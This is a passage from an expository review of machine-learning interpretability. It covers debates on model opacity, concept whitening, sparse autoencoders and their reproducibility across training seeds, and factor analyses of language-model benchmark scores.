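Linear maps leave less room for invented structure, but they may not be easier to understand. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) calls a model *fathomable* if a person can take in all of it at once and *intelligible* if a person can at least inspect it. A small linear model is both. Zerilli considers a very large linear model intelligible because it is linear, though it is no longer fathomable, and he considers deep networks neither fathomable nor intelligible.

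Søgaard disagrees, and tests the claim by taking a model that everyone finds transparent, adding one property and checking whether it becomes opaque. To test size, he uses a linear classifier that judges film reviews by adding up the evidence from single words. Four positive words might outweigh two negative ones in a 50-word review, and eight might outweigh four in a 100-word review. As the reviews get longer, there are too many relevant words for anyone to hold in short-term memory, although the classifier is still linear. Søgaard concludes that size alone is sufficient for inference-opacity, where experts can't say why a model gives its output.

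For nonlinearity, he combines two simple rules:

f(x) = 3x + 4 if x is above 30, and x otherwise

g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) is above 15, and x otherwise

The result is x for values up to 15, 4x + 3 between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. This function is nonlinear, but anyone can check it by hand. Another of Søgaard's examples starts with a small classifier that Zerilli would find intelligible and adds a rule that reports "confident" whenever the classifier's probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. The rule is easy to follow, but because it is nonlinear, it would make the model unintelligible on Zerilli's account. Søgaard found no small inference-opaque model in the literature and proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that none exist.

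These examples show that nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque, but it may still make a large model harder to understand. In a linear model with a million inputs, raising one input by 1 changes the output by the same amount whatever the other inputs are. In Søgaard's decision tree, which accepts red cylinders and blue boxes, the effect of colour depends on shape, because changing red to blue makes the tree reject a cylinder but accept a box. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a linear rule needs 20 weights and a threshold, while a rule with unrestricted interactions may need a separate entry for each of the 1,048,576 combinations.

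Søgaard could correctly reply that the number of entries is again a matter of size, but the description is so long because of nonlinearity. Zerilli therefore has a point about questions that concern a single input, and Søgaard is right that linearity does not make a decision with thousands of inputs understandable as a whole.

Søgaard describes explanation as a trade-off between faithfulness and brevity, as in summarizing a novel. An analyst looks for a smaller model with parameters θᵃ that minimizes

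Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢᵃ, yᵢᵒ) + λ ‖θᵃ‖₀

Here yᵢᵒ is the original model's output for example i, yᵢᵃ is the smaller model's output, and ℓ measures the difference between them. ‖θᵃ‖₀ is the number of nonzero parameters, and λ sets how strongly they are penalized. Removing 19 of every 20 parameters from a million-parameter network still leaves 50,000, which is far too many to read.

By this standard, the invertible translator is perfectly faithful but far too long. Together with ResNet-50 it reproduces every output, so the first term is zero, but it multiplies the number of weights by about five. People actually read a short explanation, that the answer depends on roundness and hardly on greyness. This explanation is incomplete, because most of what distinguishes one animal from another is presumably in the residual block, which has no explanation.

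A linear translator for ResNet-50's 2,048 activations would still need about 4.2 million weights, so Søgaard would call it opaque, although Zerilli would call it intelligible. The better argument for linear translators is that they are less able to add structure that was not in the activations, which matters even if nobody reads the weights. People can rely on an instrument they do not fully understand if they can check its results, and they can check a translator's results using new pairs of pictures and untrained networks.

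### Building labelled axes into the network

The other way to avoid an opaque translator is to build the factors into the network. *Concept whitening*, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, replaces one of an image classifier's normalization layers with a layer that whitens the activations and then rotates them. The method uses labelled examples to choose the rotation, rather than the statistics of the data as independent component analysis does, so that pictures of beds, for instance, have high values on one axis and pictures of lamps on another. The later layers receive these coordinates directly, so no translator is needed.

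Esser and colleagues claim that changing an architecture to make it interpretable always reduces performance. Chen, Bei and Rudin reported that their layer did not reduce accuracy on the tasks they tried, which is evidence against "always", though accuracy might still fall on harder tasks. Their method also requires someone to supply labelled examples and retrain the network, and the result explains the retrained network rather than the one already in use.

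A labelled axis also may not contain all of the network's information about its concept. Whitening removes only correlations, and uncorrelated coordinates can still depend on each other. For example, if a has a standard normal distribution, a² − 1 is uncorrelated with a but completely determined by it. Later layers could therefore use information about beds from axes with other labels or none. Changing the bed axis and watching the output would show what that axis does, but not whether the network also stores information about beds elsewhere.

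### Are there separate parts to find?

All these methods assume that the network contains separable factors. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) doubts that there is good reason to think such factors correspond to things in the world the network models. He distinguishes fine-grained models, in which most parts stand for something in the world, from highly idealized ones, and places deep networks in the second group. A simple regression is fine-grained because nearly every variable corresponds to something measured. An example of a highly idealized model is one that some physicists have used to represent fluids as points on a grid. It can reproduce the large-scale flow even though the grid corresponds to nothing in a real fluid.

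Duede's argument starts from the idea that a network's representations are fully distributed, so that every unit takes part in representing every content. If so, only the whole network could represent anything in particular. Changing a single weight, adding one training example or training again changes each unit's contribution, so any meaning a unit seemed to have would be highly contingent or arbitrary. Duede compares this to the Fourier transform, which describes a signal as a sum of waves, so that a change at one point in the signal affects all of them.

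Duede applies this doubt to a network that predicts the energy needed to form a material from its elements. Its developers saw that activations in the first layer grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, and concluded that the network had learned essential chemistry. Duede replies that this pattern does not show that the layer represents chemical facts, or that later layers combine those facts into more complex ones.

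The best answer uses his own comparison to the Fourier transform, which spreads a local change over all the waves but has an inverse that recovers the change exactly. Likewise, in the network that stores x + y and x − y, neither unit represents x, but half their sum does. So when a factor is distributed over many units, no single unit represents it, but a combination of them may. An analyst can test this by changing the combination and watching the output.

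This answer concerns the variables that the network uses, while Duede directs his argument mainly at people who read a network as a description of the world. He accepts that a network can be distributed and still process information in ways that researchers can study. The digit classifier is an example, since changes to the digit block affect its answers and changes to the colour block do not. Researchers can learn about the classifier from this even if they learn nothing new about digits.

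His point about retraining is harder to answer. An analyst can fit a new translator to each trained copy, but Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible translator might find the same blocks in any network, trained or not. Agreement between copies is stronger evidence if the translator is simple. But a simple translator may not be enough, since even the best rotation between Nelson and colleagues' two versions of Pythia-160M left about two-thirds of the mismatch.

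## Sparse autoencoders on language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a network's activations into many more coordinates, often 16 or 32 times as many, whereas an invertible translator keeps the number the same. For any one input, the SAE sets nearly all of its coordinates to zero. Researchers use SAEs mainly on language models, which compute a separate list of activations for every token (a word or part of a word). They hope each coordinate stands for one concept, so that a reader can learn what the model is processing from the few nonzero coordinates.

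### More factors than measurements

An SAE uses the same kind of weighted sum as factor analysis, x = Λf + ε, but with far more factors than measurements. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual form. For a list x of n activations, the encoder computes m strengths, with m larger than n, and the decoder rebuilds the activations from them:

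z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_enc and b_dec are lists of constants. The function σ produces the zeros, for example by replacing every negative number with zero (a function known as ReLU). Each column of W_dec is a direction in the space of activations and corresponds to a column of loadings in Λ. A *feature* is one of these directions together with its strength on a given input. Training minimizes

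E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁]

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the strengths, so a larger λ penalizes the use of many features more heavily. A *TopK* SAE drops this penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths, setting the rest to zero.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rely on sparsity where factor analysis relies on uncorrelated factors. With at least as many factors as measurements, uncorrelated factors can reproduce any table of covariances, so requiring them would rule nothing out. Suppose a network has only two activations and an SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activations (3, 3) are 3 times the first direction plus 3 times the second, but also about 4.24 times the third. The sparsity penalty grows with the sum of the strengths, so it is lower when the SAE uses only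 the third feature (4.24) than when it uses the first two (6). Using the third feature is correct if a single concept produced the activations and wrong if two concepts happened to occur together.

The extra factors make an SAE large. Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. An SAE with 65,536 features needs 4,096 × 65,536 weights for its encoder and the same number for its decoder, or about 537 million per layer. SAEs for all 32 layers would have about 17 billion weights, roughly twice as many as the model itself. Søgaard would call such an SAE opaque. But a person reads only the features that are active on a given token, perhaps 50 or 100, each with a short description based on the texts that activate it.

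### Superposition

Many individual units in a language model respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2022, this happens because the network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and adding up the active ones.

A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in this space is typically about 1/√4096 = 0.016 in size, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. If 40 features of strength 1 are active, a reading along the direction of an inactive feature is typically off by about √40 × 0.016 = 0.1. If 4,000 are active, the error is about 1, as large as the signal of an active feature. Superposition therefore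 works only if few features are active at once, which is the main argument for looking for a sparse description.

SAEs also rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) objects that the two hypotheses leave the relation between activations and human concepts unclear. It derives that, under several conditions, activations are approximately a weighted sum of the logarithms of concept probabilities, such as the probability that a text is in the past tense. Its method tries to recover these logarithms, but it also needs sparsity to choose among the many sets of logarithms that would give the same activations.

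In 2023, Bricken et al. and Huben et al. applied SAEs to small transformers and found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology, among others. By 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on two of the largest models of the time, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Some hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to verify safety properties, for instance that the model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that this hope seems to presuppose one correct list.

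### Repeating the training with another seed

To test that assumption, Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and only the random seed for the starting weights differed.

The order of the features is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the average similarity as high as possible. They did this twice, once for the encoder's weights and once for the decoder's. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

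A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the definition is not especially strict. The similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of features whose partners were largely unrelated to them, so the unshared features were not narrowly missing the threshold.

Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in an average one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features were hard to describe, but some were as clear as the shared ones. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A description of it predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1, yet the second SAE had no similar feature.

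The overlap rose with longer training and fell when the SAE had more features or more of them could be active at once. SAEs with the L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier work with smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had reported more than 90% shared features. But listing all of a model's features requires a large SAE, and Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, responded that researchers should measure consistency routinely and can raise it. With suitable architectural choices, TopK SAEs on language-model activations reached a consistency of 0.80. This figure is the average similarity between matched features, so it is compatible with a much lower percentage of shared features. If half the features had perfect matches and the other half had matches with a cosine of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but Paulo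 and Belrose would count only the first half as shared. Song and colleagues also found that more consistent features had more similar descriptions.

### When the dictionary agrees but the explanations differ

The directions in an SAE form its *dictionary*. Two SAEs with the same dictionary can still explain the same token with different features. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and a TopK SAE keeps two features per token. The activations (1.4, 1.4) are the sum of the last two directions, but also 1.4 times the first plus 1.4 times the second. Both pairs reconstruct the activations perfectly. In their work on identifiable SAEs, Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the activations equally well with different active features.

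They also proved that two SAEs must nearly agree, in both their dictionaries and their active features, under these conditions:

- Both SAEs reconstruct almost every input accurately.
- The features active on any two inputs are, taken together, sufficiently distinct from one another.
- Features occur in varied combinations. In particular, no two features always occur together, and for each feature some pair of inputs has that feature and no other in common.
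- Within each combination, the strengths vary enough.

The second condition has a precise form. For any strengths z that use only the features active on the two inputs,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖W_dec z‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where δ is a small number. The four directions above violate it if one input uses the first two and another input uses the last two. Strengths of 1.4, 1.4, −1 and −1 add up to the zero vector, although the strengths themselves are far from zero. An analyst can measure on a trained SAE how nearly the condition holds, which is an advantage over assumptions about an unknown drawing process.

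Nelson and colleagues then changed the TopK SAE in three steps to bring it closer to these conditions. They allowed negative strengths, since ordinary SAEs often waste two features on opposite directions. They added a penalty for violating the second condition, and they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer five times. To measure the overlap between two SAEs with different seeds, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. The table gives the average overlap for artificial activations made from 4,096 random directions and for activations from Pythia-160M.

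| Version of the SAE | Overlap on artificial activations | Overlap on Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| With the added penalty | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| With the five-step encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 |

With 40 active features per token, two SAEs with an overlap of 0.40 agree on about 23 of them, and two with an overlap of 0.63 agree on about 31. All three changes together solved the artificial problem but made the language model's features slightly less reproducible than those of the original TopK SAE. This version also reconstructed the language model's activations most accurately, so accuracy was again a poor guide to stability. Nelson and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of training, but real activations may also not fit the assumptions as the artificial data did.

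*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the order of the tokens to obtain uniqueness. It assumes that a concept's strength at one token depends on concepts at earlier tokens, which play much the same role as the iVAE's recorded side variable. If this influence varies enough and each concept affects only a few others, the concepts are unique except for order and scale. However, the method assumes an invertible linear map between concepts and activations. Such a map allows no more concepts than activations, so the guarantee does not cover superposition.

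### Untrained models and random directions

A perfectly reproducible feature might still not reflect anything the language model has learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that in several settings these SAEs received average interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained transformers.

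An SAE can score well on a network with random weights because such a network still turns different words into different activations. The SAE can therefore find a feature that is active on one particular word, and a person can describe that feature easily. This means a high average score is not evidence of learned concepts, much as an alignment map's perfect accuracy was not evidence of a learned algorithm. SAEs on trained models may still find other kinds of features.

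Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 features and the correct average number of active features.

When all directions were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three types recovered almost none. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200, although it accounted for about 67% of the variance in the activations. It differs from TopK only in limiting the average number of active features over a batch of inputs, rather than the number for each input. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter per-input limit allows fewer alternative solutions, which would make it the inductive bias that determines whether the SAE recovers the directions.

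In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times more common than others. All four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%. The SAEs found the common directions and missed the rare ones, which contribute little to the reconstruction error.

The artificial problem is harder than a real one in at least one respect, because its active directions interfere more with one another. With 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, the typical interference is √(20/100) = 0.45 of a feature's strength. With 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, it would be 0.26 if the directions were random. Still, TopK's success with equally common directions shows that the data were sufficient to find them, so the other three types failed because of their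 own limitations.

Nobody knows the true features of Gemma-2-2B, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. The first had a decoder with fixed random directions. The second had fixed random encoder weights, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder. In the third, the decoder's directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

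| Measure | Handicapped SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well automatic descriptions predict a feature's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well single features match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| How precisely edits change one attribute and no others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The table supports this conclusion, but its first column does not show the score of pure chance, because each handicapped version still trains part of the network. An SAE with random decoder directions can learn when each feature should be active, which is what the automatic descriptions cover. The directions in the third version can also carry a good deal of learned information. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a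 cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

### Four known concepts in generated sentences

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs separate concepts known in advance. A program generated 382,459 training sentences, each labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The researchers could control how often two values, such as "positive" and "science", occurred together. They trained several types of SAE on the activations of Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-70M, and compared them with probes trained on the labels.

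The probes matched the concepts substantially better than single SAE features did, until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. Above that, the advantage went to a type of SAE that learns from differences between the activations of two sentences. Like the methods that learn from pairs of pictures, it gets extra information from the pairing. It stayed accurate even when the two concepts were perfectly correlated.

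Most SAE features corresponded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier usually needed about ten features to reach its full accuracy.

Because most features followed only one concept, Mueller and colleagues expected that changing a feature would affect only that concept. They took the feature most closely correlated with each concept, set it to five times its highest value in the training data, and let the model continue its computation, an intervention known as *steering*. They then used a probe on the last layer to measure how much every concept had changed.

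The target concept usually changed as intended, but other concepts changed too. Mueller and colleagues divided the change in the target by the sum of the changes in all values of the other three concepts to get a selectivity score. When the concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the data, SAEs with ReLU averaged 0.29 on Pythia-70M and 0.25 on Gemma-2-2B. TopK SAEs did better, with 0.84 and 0.45. A score of 0.29 means the unwanted changes added up to 3.4 times the intended one. Since the sum covers seven to nine values, a typical unwanted change was about 40% as large as the intended one.

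This happened because each feature had a broad effect of its own, not because the features interacted. Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their individual effects (R² of at least 0.98). Features can therefore contribute separately to the activations without having separate effects on the output. One possible reason, which Mueller and colleagues take from earlier work, is that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. The sentences came from a simple grammar, and five times the maximum is a strong intervention, so interference may differ in ordinary use.

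Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed one active feature at a time in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. For most features, the changes did not follow a single direction across contexts, so no one description of the feature's effect on the output would be accurate.

This inconsistency is expected for some features. Hoang and colleagues distinguish features tied to a fact, such as which country a city belongs to, from features tied to an operation, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. A copying feature plays the same role in each text, but the word to be copied differs, so removing the feature lowers the score of "enlarged" in one text and of some other word in the next. But features tied to facts also usually affected the output in several directions, so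 the distinction explains only part of the inconsistency.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

Language models represent the days of the week as a cycle. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined activations from Llama 3.1 8B for texts that differed mainly in the day, year, temperature or colour they mentioned. The activations lay along smooth curves or surfaces, called *manifolds*, with similar values next to each other. Moving the activations gradually from the average for one value to that for a neighbouring value also changed the model's output gradually, so the shape affects the model's behaviour.

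In an idealized version, the seven days are points on a circle around zero, about 51 degrees apart, with Wednesday at (1, 0) and Thursday at (0.62, 0.78). No single direction covers the circle, even though it represents one concept. An SAE whose strengths cannot be negative needs at least three directions to reach every point, such as three spaced 120 degrees apart. Bhalla and colleagues call it *capture* when a small, fixed group of features covers the whole manifold. The alternative is *tiling*, where each feature covers one stretch of the curve. If an SAE had a separate feature for each day, an analyst looking at them one by one would not learn that Wednesday is next to Thursday or that the days form a cycle.

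The researchers trained five types of SAE and kept those that accounted for more than 85% of the variance. All of these spread each manifold over a large, partly redundant set of features, with many features active for the same value. In the manifold for years, some features followed the last digit, so they were active every ten years, while others followed the decade. The features preserve the order of the years, but a reader has to combine them to see it.

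Bhalla and colleagues, many of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, use this geometry to defend SAEs against some of the negative results, including those on steering and on differences between seeds. Multiplying the Wednesday feature by five moves the activations from (1, 0) to (5, 0), far off the circle, whereas getting to Thursday means moving around it. If a concept varies continuously around the circle, the three directions can be rotated by any angle and still cover it equally well. Two runs with different seeds may therefore return different features that describe the same circle, just as rotated factors describe the same test scores.

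This plausibly explains part of the disagreement between runs, but it can't explain all of it. The artificial activations of Korznikov and colleagues contained only straight directions, and three of four types of SAE still failed to find them. If two runs divide the same circle differently, their features for it should span the same plane, even though no feature in one run matches a feature in the other. Pairing single features, as Paulo and Belrose did, cannot detect this agreement.

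Bhalla and colleagues also searched without labels for groups of features that belong to the same manifold. Features that cover a manifold jointly tend to be active together, while features that tile it tend to exclude one another. They therefore looked for strong links of either kind, after accounting for how often each feature is active. The search found known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. The researchers consider the method unreliable because features that respond to several things obscure the links, but know of no better option until someone builds a method that looks for curves and surfaces directly.

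### Known targets and unknown ones

A simpler method is usually better than an SAE when an analyst can already label the concept. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods such as probes whenever the concepts are known in advance. Text classifiers built on SAEs did better in some comparisons, but Lamsiyah and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to weak baselines. They review work by Kantamneni and colleagues in which the apparent benefit of SAE features shrank when ordinary probes could also combine information from all the tokens in a text.

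An SAE method also scored lower than a simpler one on a steering benchmark. The benchmark tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language while staying relevant to the question. The simpler method subtracts the average activations for other languages from the average for the target language and adds the difference to the model's activations. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, this scored 84.5, while the same subtraction on SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods intervened at different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. Korznikov and colleagues list a 2025 report by Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind among the studies in which SAEs underperformed in practical applications.

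The main defence of SAEs is the title of a 2025 paper by Peng, Movva and colleagues, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. A probe can find only what someone has thought to label, whereas an SAE gives the analyst thousands of candidates to look through, including unexpected ones such as the group for measurement uncertainty. Lamsiyah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their review. They advise starting with a probe for a known target and with simple directions for steering, and think SAEs are most justified when one detailed set of features can serve many different questions.

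The uses Bhalla and colleagues cite include exploratory work of this kind. OpenAI has used SAEs to debug networks it runs at large scale, and other researchers have used them to find possible biomarkers in a model trained on epigenetic data, which record chemical changes that affect how genes are used. SAEs can also be part of a working system. One group improved searches across languages by removing the features associated with a text's language, which made texts with the same meaning easier to match. The search results can be checked directly, so the method's success does not depend on whether the features are the model's own variables.

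Some of the faults of SAEs also matter less for discovery, because someone who finds a suspicious feature can treat its description as a hypothesis, test it on new texts and change the feature to see what happens. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that even a successful change may not reveal the mechanism the model normally uses. In one example they discuss, an edit changed the model's answer by sending a signal along a previously inactive route.

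*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends that researchers treat SAE features as one valid approximate description of a model rather than as its true features, and that they report how many features recur with other seeds. This number matters most when someone wants to use an SAE to show that a model lacks a concept. If a search for features related to deception finds none, the model may have none, but an SAE trained with another seed might have found one. The artificial data suggest that SAEs are most likely to miss rare features.

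## Factor analysis of language models' test scores

Sparse autoencoders and invertible translators need a network's activations, which companies rarely release for their most capable models. Outsiders can still test such a model and score its answers. Some researchers have therefore returned to the original form of factor analysis, with language models in place of pupils. In x = Λf + ε, x now lists one model's scores on p tests, and f lists its values on k hidden abilities. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls this analogy with psychology mathematical rather than cognitive. The equations require only a table of scores, and they apply whether or not anything inside the models resembles a human ability.

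### Three factors in 29 models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reported what they believed was the first study of this kind. They took scores from HELM, a public collection of tests for language models, and left out tasks with many missing scores or no clear link to a cognitive ability. This left 27 tasks and 29 models with 410 million to 530 billion weights. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56. A rule that balances fit against simplicity suggested three factors, which the researchers allowed to correlate.

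| Factor | Share of variance | Examples of tasks with high loadings | Correlation with the logarithm of model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 33% | Answering questions about a passage, summarizing news articles | 0.70 |
| Language modelling | 31% | Predicting the next token in collections of English text | 0.49 |
| Reasoning | 17% | School mathematics, finding patterns in abstract symbols | 0.51 |

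The factor model fit the data poorly. Its CFI, a common index of fit, was 0.70, and psychologists usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit because they had only 29 models with which to estimate the 351 correlations among 27 tasks. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method and got much the same factors. The grouping therefore does not depend on the estimation method, but both analyses used the same 29 models, so they cannot show that other models would produce the same grouping.

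Another weakness is that one or two models account for most of the variance in some of the factor scores that the researchers published. Two versions of one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, have reasoning scores of 3.11 and 3.58. The next highest score is 1.04, and the rest are below 0.7. The two versions account for 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so this factor mainly separates them from the other 27 models. Any other trait that set the pair apart would also have looked like reasoning. Similarly, a single small model, text-ada-001, accounts for 56% of the variance in the language modelling scores. OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, so it probably also accounts for much of the reported correlation of −0.50 between such training and language modelling.

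### One general factor

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a much larger sample. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 remained. The correlations among their 12 tests were all positive, which psychologists call a *positive manifold*, and the average correlation was 0.73. People's scores on mental tests show the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman explained the pattern in people by a single general intelligence, which he called g.

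Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that loaded on every test and accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in people. A smaller factor affected only the tests of knowledge and reading. This factor model fitted well, although they had adjusted it after seeing the data to let three pairs of tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. They called the general factor "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether it reflected intelligence or learned expertise.

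The two studies disagree less than their numbers of factors suggest. If factors can correlate, a general ability can show up as correlations between them. In Burnell and colleagues' data, comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning, while language modelling and reasoning correlated at 0.22, which is 0.43 × 0.51. One higher-level factor, practically identical to comprehension, would reproduce all three correlations. These estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the smallest runs from −0.14 to 0.53. Still, the scores can be described by either three correlated abilities or a general ability that accounts for their correlations, just as the four school tests could be described by either two separate abilities or a general ability and a contrast.

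*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used principal components instead of factors. The first component was a weighted average of all the tests, the second emphasized mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together the three accounted for about 97% of the variance in scores.

Three studies from 2026 also find a dominant first dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analysed ten widely used tests, *AGC-Bench* analysed creative tasks in six domains, and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* analysed five tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

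| Study | Models | Tests or domains | Share of variance for the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These shares come from different methods, and they also depend on the number of tests. If every pair of k tests correlates at r, the first principal component accounts for

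(1 + (k − 1) r) / k

of the variance. For r = 0.5 this is 60% with five tests but only 51% with 39, so a short list of tests makes the first component look stronger.

*AGC-Bench* interprets its factor as creativity. When its researchers statistically removed fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the factor still accounted for 76.8% of the variance. They conclude that creativity is not just fluid reasoning. But one measure of reasoning captures general capability imperfectly, so much of that 76.8% could still be general capability.

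### What remains after the first dimension

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, examines the variation in scores that the first component leaves out. The analysis used a broad set of tests from 2023 or later and filled in missing scores using those of similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance. The second was only slightly larger than the second component of random data. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model acts over many steps, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and difficult mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest scores on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five with the lowest scores were all from OpenAI.

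The second component may therefore reflect a company's priorities. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic concentrated on programming agents, and that this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. This explanation is plausible, but the component is so close to the level of noise that it is weak evidence.

Each test also measures something the others do not. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from six benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). It compared six possible factor structures, partly by how well each predicted held-back answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A single general factor scored 0.90, and adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 0.95. Letting the benchmark factors correlate fitted the observed correlations more closely but lowered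 the prediction score to 0.77, a sign of overfitting. Six unrelated benchmark factors without a general factor also scored 0.95, so the predictions alone do not show that a general factor is necessary. The argument for including one is that unrelated factors cannot explain why scores on different benchmarks correlate.

Krakauer reports that the general factor has recently weakened. On four tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024 on. He links the drop to the arrival of models specialized in reasoning. But the 64% figure comes from four models, which he acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so even in random data the first component would account for at least a third of the variance, and usually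 much more. The best models were also approaching the maximum score on some tests, which leaves little variation for a factor to explain.

### Thomson's many small abilities

Test scores should have a strong first factor if every test draws on one central capacity. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that such a factor can also arise without a central capacity, if each test draws on a random sample of many small, independent abilities.

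Suppose there are 100 abilities, each with variance 1, and a test score is the sum of the abilities that the test uses. Two tests each use 50 of them, chosen at random. On average, half of the first test's abilities also belong to the second, so the tests share 25. The variance of each score is 50, because it is a sum of 50 independent abilities. The covariance is 25, because only the shared abilities contribute to it. The correlation is therefore about

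25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5

The overlap between two tests is nearly always between 20 and 30, so the correlations are between 0.4 and 0.6. An analyst with a dozen such tests would find a positive manifold and one general factor with a loading of about 0.71 on every test, since 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.5. If each test used 73 of the 100 abilities, the average correlation would be 0.73, as in Ilić and Gignac's data.

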